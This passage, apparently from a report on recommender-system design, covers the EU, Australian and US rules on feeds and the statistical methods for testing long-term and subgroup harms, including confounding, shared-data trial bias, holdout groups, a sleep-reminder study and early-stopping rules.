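The European Union has the broadest rules. According to Trattner's summary, Article 27 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order content, it must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. These platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks from their design, including risks to mental well-being, and pay for yearly independent audits. The Act doesn't prescribe an objective, but a very large platform that maximises watch time has to look for evidence of harm and respond to it.

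The European Commission has applied these duties to addictive design. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act with features including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. TikTok has a right to reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The finding matters to designers because it covers the recommender as well as the interface.

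For minors, the Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. A system that lets a user's request lose its effect after a few contrary clicks would not meet these recommendations. Trattner notes that the guidelines are voluntary, but that the Commission considers them when judging whether a platform protects minors as the Act requires. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may cover unfair personalisation, but it was still at the planning stage in November 2026.

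According to *Amusing or addictive?* (eNCA, September 2026), a news agency report, the Australian government's proposed "my feed, my way" plan would require platforms to let users opt out of recommendation algorithms and see mainly posts from friends, family and pages they follow. It would also make companies responsible for protecting under-18s from harmful content, with fines if they fail. The plan wouldn't change the default or the objective for users who don't opt out, who could be the majority. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people across six countries, only one in five wanted to turn personalised recommendations off.

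An off switch also leaves people with only two options, a feed personalised for engagement or one that isn't personalised at all. Neither suits someone who wants a personalised feed that serves their long-term interests. The low survey figure therefore doesn't show that the other four in five are happy with what their feeds maximise.

Some US states have changed the default for minors. Two 2024 laws, New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, bar platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Both still allow posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law while a challenge by NetChoice, an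 industry group, continued. From January 1, 2027, platforms must take reasonable steps under California's law to establish which users are minors. Until then, its restrictions apply only to users the platforms know are minors.

Both laws define an addictive feed by its use of information about the user, whatever the system maximises. A feed that chose science videos because a 15-year-old had said they were worth watching could therefore need a parent's consent, just like one built to maximise watch time. To serve minors, a company that designs for lasting value would still need either that consent or a feed that works without personal data.

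## Test for long-term effects and for harm to particular groups

The European Union requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their recommenders. An ordinary product test can miss these risks because it lasts a few weeks and measures averages, while harm may build up over months or fall on a minority of users. A better procedure starts with tests on past data and simulated users. These put nobody at risk and are good for rejecting bad designs, but they provide little evidence about how people will respond. The procedure then moves to a randomised trial, a comparison group kept for a year or more, and measurements after the change ends.

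### Past data

Offline evaluation typically hides some of each person's recorded choices and checks how well a new system predicts them. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) reports that this kind of evaluation dominates research in the field. It can identify a system that predicts badly, but accurate predictions can still produce useless recommendations. In one of the survey's examples, a system recommends the new *Star Wars* film to a fan of the series, who almost certainly knows about it already.

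The log also depends on how the old system chose what to show. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes how this can mislead a new model that doesn't use all the information that guided those choices. Suppose people watch a recommended documentary 60% of the time on a television and 10% on a phone, and a recommended clip 40% of the time on either. If the old system recommended documentaries only on televisions, a new model that ignores the device will estimate a 60% success rate for documentaries and recommend them to everyone. If half the users are on phones, the true rate is 35%, lower than the 40% for clips.

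### Simulated users

A simulation can cover years of use in an afternoon, test policies that would be unethical to try on people, and reveal faults before launch. However, *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that success in a simulation doesn't justify claiming success in the real world.

A simulator built on a theory of the user cannot confirm that theory. Suppose a team believes, like Agarwal and colleagues, that lasting return is a sign of value. It builds simulated users who keep returning only after valuable sessions, trains a policy to maximise lasting return, and finds that the policy increases value. This result was guaranteed because the team built the simulator to equate return with value. Another team believes that lasting return is habit and builds its simulated users accordingly. In its simulator, the same policy leads users to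 spend their evenings on things they regret. Even if neither team made an error, running either simulation longer would not show which theory is right.

Real data can test a simulator if the team didn't use them to build it. For example, the team could check whether the simulator correctly predicts the results of past randomised trials, including how different groups responded. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a physical model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s and calibrated with measurements from the bay. The model indicated that a proposed dam would not improve the water supply and would do severe ecological damage. Many simulations of recommenders are meant only to show that some mechanism could produce an effect. They don't need to be realistic to do this, but a platform can't use them to find out how large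 the effect will be.

### Can other researchers reproduce the results?

Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulation studies of filter bubbles, in which people see an increasingly narrow range of content. Two studies suggested that recommendation algorithms cause the narrowing. The other two attributed it to users' own preferences and behaviour, and one of these found that recommendations could prevent it. These findings may not conflict, because some of the studies measured how much each person's choices narrowed over time, while others measured how similar different people's choices became. A recommender could broaden each person's choices while making everyone's choices more alike.

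Winecoff and colleagues also tried to reproduce two published simulations, which took months even though both papers described their methods in detail. One simulation measured how much recommenders make similar users behave alike. The original study paired users by the algorithm's current estimate of their tastes, while Winecoff and colleagues at first paired them by their true tastes, a difference of one line of code out of hundreds. With the original pairing, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one would. With the other, two of the standard algorithms made them less alike. Both results were averages over 400 runs, so chance doesn't explain the reversal.

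Winecoff and colleagues reproduced only two studies, so this doesn't show how common such problems are. They also cite evidence that some widely praised improvements in recommendation algorithms disappeared when the algorithms were compared with strong older methods. A platform should therefore ask for the code behind a promising simulation and check whether the result holds under other reasonable definitions of the outcome.

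### The randomised trial

In a randomised trial, the platform assigns some users to the new system and others to the old one. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference shows the effect of the assignment. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation provides, but it covers only the outcomes the platform measures during the trial.

Trials of learning systems have another problem, which Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Both systems usually train on data from all users, so each learns from what the other recommends. The researchers found evidence of this in a trial that promoted recently published content in some countries. In the other countries, users engaged more with the promoted items where their country's content overlapped more with that of the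 countries that had the promotion.

Sharing data between an old and a new recommender system can prevent the new one from correcting a mistake. In the documentary example, a new system that trained only on its own users would soon estimate the success rate correctly, at 35%. But if it shares data equally with the old system, which still shows documentaries only on televisions, the combined rate is 43%. This is above the 40% for clips, so the new system keeps recommending documentaries to everyone. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* shows the same effect in a simulated trial.

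Sharing data between the two systems in a trial can even make the worse one look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares an algorithm that always picks the item with the best results so far with one that sometimes tries others. On its own, the first algorithm may stop picking a good item after a few unlucky results. In a shared trial, it learns about that item from the other algorithm's experiments without having to run any itself, so it appears better. The trial still ranks the two correctly if the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much. Misranking is a particular danger for systems designed for lasting value, since they may need to try unfamiliar items to learn what a person values.

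Li and colleagues suggest a check that fits how companies already launch features. The platform gradually moves more users to the system that looked better in the trial. If average performance across all users falls during this rollout, that system is probably the wrong choice.

A platform can also train each system only on its own users' data, but this gives both systems less data and hurts the one with the smaller group more. Brennan and colleagues describe a design with two equal groups, in which everyone else gets the old system and is left out of the comparison. A platform can instead assign whole clusters of users with similar tastes to the same system, so that less of what one system learns is relevant to the other's users. Switching the entire platform back and forth between systems works poorly for measuring long-term effects, because a habit formed in one period carries over into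 the next.

### A comparison group that lasts a year

A platform can detect slower effects by keeping a random group of users on an older version while everyone else receives updates. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from an expert group, would require platforms to run such "holdout" experiments continuously, each for at least 12 months. Platforms would have to publish the overall results and let an independent party audit them. In its version for policymakers worldwide, the institute adds that platforms should measure and disclose the harm their recommenders do to groups at risk.

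A holdout shows the combined effect of a year's changes, including those whose individual effects are too small for a short trial to detect. It doesn't show which change was responsible, so the platform still needs separate trials. The older version also has to stop learning from the other users, or it will gradually resemble the new one.

The comparison must include people who leave. Suppose 80 of 100 users rate their time on the platform 7 out of 10 and the other 20 rate it 2, for an average of 6. If a change drives the 20 unhappy users away, the remaining users' average is 7, even though nobody likes the service any better. The analysis should include everyone originally assigned to each test group, and the platform should survey a sample of those who left.

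### After the change ends

Measuring users' behavior after a change ends can show whether it altered the users themselves. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google did this for search advertisements. Google showed two groups of users different advertisements for about three months, then treated both groups identically. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned during the trial, for example to ignore advertisements.

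Google also measured this learning during the trial. Each day it gave the new treatment to a different random sample of people who normally received the old one, and compared them with people who had received the new treatment throughout. Both groups saw the same kind of advertisements that day, so the difference reflected their past exposure. The studies helped persuade Google to cut advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

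The results of this method are harder to interpret when the system personalises. Two people may have the same algorithm after the trial but still get different recommendations, because the system collected different data about them during it. A lasting difference could mean that the users changed, that the system's model of them changed, or both.

### The sleep reminders that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign in which this distinction mattered. A Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users wanted to reduce late-night viewing, so it had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. The campaign lasted about a week, in late April and early May 2022.

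A random tenth of the platform's users formed the campaign group. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system boosted the reminders' ranking scores for that user until one appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users each from the campaign and control groups, all active on the first day. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

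During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The researchers followed both groups for eight more weeks. Their weekly analysis gives slightly different figures for the first week.

| Weeks after the campaign week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
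| 8 | +3.6% | No clear difference |

The evidence for lasting effects is much stronger for late-night use than for total use. After the campaign week, the estimates for total use are at most about twice their standard errors.

Luo and colleagues think users' responses to the reminders gave the algorithm information about tastes it had missed. In their model, a platform that rarely shows someone celebrity content gets little data on whether they like it, and changes how much it shows only once its estimate of their taste has moved far enough. Suppose it shows a user 20% celebrity content, the user would ideally like 50%, and it adjusts only if its estimate moves by more than 10 percentage points. If a week of ordinary data moves the estimate a fifth of the way from 20% to 50%, to 26%, the platform changes nothing. If the responses to a reminder move it halfway, to 35%, the platform raises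 the share to 35% and keeps it there after the campaign.

Several tests support this explanation. The campaign had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking does not control. The mix of recommendations also changed over the eight weeks after the campaign, with the share 3.9% higher for games, 2.5% higher for anime, and 2.4% lower for books. Categories that celebrity fans already saw more of tended to gain most.

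The researchers also considered whether the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content. People watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category, and the increase was not clearly related to a category's connection with celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category, though they acknowledge they can't completely rule out an advertising effect.

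Other results fit the explanation less well. The share of celebrity recommendations rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share of game recommendations did. If the explanation is right, the largest changes should also appear among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

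Staying up late could also have caused the changes in the feed, rather than resulted from them. The ranking takes the time of day into account, so anyone who started watching later at night might have received a different mix of videos. A celebrity's friendly message could have kept people watching, and a week of late nights could then have become a habit. To test this, the platform could have excluded that week's data from the algorithm's training for a random half of each group. If the extra late-night use disappeared in that half, the algorithm's learning probably caused it.

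The true effect may be larger than the estimates, because data from the campaign group also helped train the control group's recommendations. But the reminders may have worked as intended for a few people. Among users who had not used the app at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group, though this could be chance. The study did not measure sleep or well-being, so some of the extra viewing may have replaced time on another app rather than sleep.

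Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that a platform can't judge a protective feature only by whether people close the app when they see it. The platform also has to test the system after retraining it on their responses, by tracking what the system recommends and what people do for weeks after the feature ends. It should also consider excluding responses to a sleep reminder from its estimates of what people like to watch.

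### How an average hides harm

Suppose a new policy raises the value of a service by 2% for 90% of users and lowers it by 10% for the rest, and the service was worth the same to everyone at the start. The average change is:

0.9 × 2% − 0.1 × 10% = +0.8%

The platform has to examine each group's results separately to find the harm, because a larger trial would only make it more certain that the average had improved.

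It should choose those groups before the trial, based on reasons to expect different effects. For a video feed, they might include minors, people who already watch late at night, people who have set time limits, and people who say they want to cut down. It should also include less active users, because Pinterest's one-second rule for abandoned closeups drove some of them away while overall results improved.

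A platform should define groups by characteristics users had before the trial. If a policy makes some people stay up late, the people who watch late during the trial will be different kinds of people under the two policies, and comparing them will be misleading. Estimating effects on small groups also requires a large trial. An estimate for a tenth of the users has a standard error about 3.2 times as large as an estimate for all of them, so a platform that wants the same precision needs ten times as many users.

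Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a policy affects nobody and the platform runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the platform has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect". Using a 0.25% level for each test lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes real harm harder to detect. Alternatively, the platform can search for differences in half the users and test only the most worrying ones in the other half. In either case, it should test whether the effects differ between groups, because finding a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't show that they do.

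### When to stop a trial

A trial that harms people should end early, but the usual stopping rules can miss harm to a minority. Adam, Yin and colleagues (*Should I Stop or Should I Go*, 2023) simulated trials with 2,000 participants and one check halfway through. When the treatment harmed 10% of participants and had no effect on the others, a standard rule stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was as large as one standard deviation.

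Their method, CLASH, is useful when the platform doesn't know in advance who will be harmed. At each check, it estimates the effect on every participant from the results of other people with similar characteristics. It then gives each participant a weight:

weight = Φ((estimated harm − δ)/standard error)

Here δ is the smallest harm that matters, and Φ is the normal distribution function. With δ = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.2, someone with an estimated harm of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.98, and someone with an estimated harm of 0 gets 0.31. If more data reduce the standard error to 0.05, the weight for an estimated harm of 0 falls to 0.02. CLASH then applies an ordinary stopping rule to the weighted results, so the people the treatment is most likely harming count most.

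Adam and colleagues also applied CLASH to data from a past trial of a software update with 500,000 users. The update made the experience much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three, and better in two. If the results had been checked after every 20,000 users, CLASH would have stopped the trial at 40,000 users and the standard rule at 60,000. CLASH works less well with very small samples or hundreds of user characteristics. No stopping rule can respond to harm that hasn't appeared yet, which is another reason to keep a holdout.

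Before the trial begins, the platform should write down its decision rule, including the outcomes, the smallest harm that matters, the dates of the checks and who will decide. The number of checks should be fixed because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. When there is no real effect, five equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, produce a false alarm about 14% of the time. A suitable stopping rule corrects for this.

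The team must also decide whether to stop the test for everyone or only for the people harmed. Adam and colleagues suggest that serious harm may justify ending the whole trial, while withdrawing the change from the affected group may be enough for milder harm. For example, a platform testing late-night autoplay might end the test for minors if more of them report losing sleep, but continue it for adults who show no sign of harm.

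### What to measure

The platform needs to measure outcomes that it isn't training the system to maximise. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that a design is failing its users, and recommends external surveys to check for both. The platform should compare each outcome below between users randomly assigned to different versions of the system, overall and within the groups it chose in advance.

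| Outcome | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Time per day and time late at night | Use rises but satisfaction doesn't |
| Reflective satisfaction | Ask a day or a week later whether the time was well spent | Ratings fall in any group |
| Regret | External surveys about unwanted use and loss of control | More people say they tried to stop and couldn't |
| Sleep or displaced activity | Sleep diaries, or questions about what people gave up | People sleep less or drop things they value |
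| Return | Number of weeks with at least one visit | Return rises together with regret |
| Departure | Closed accounts, long absences and surveys of those who left | One group leaves more often than the others |
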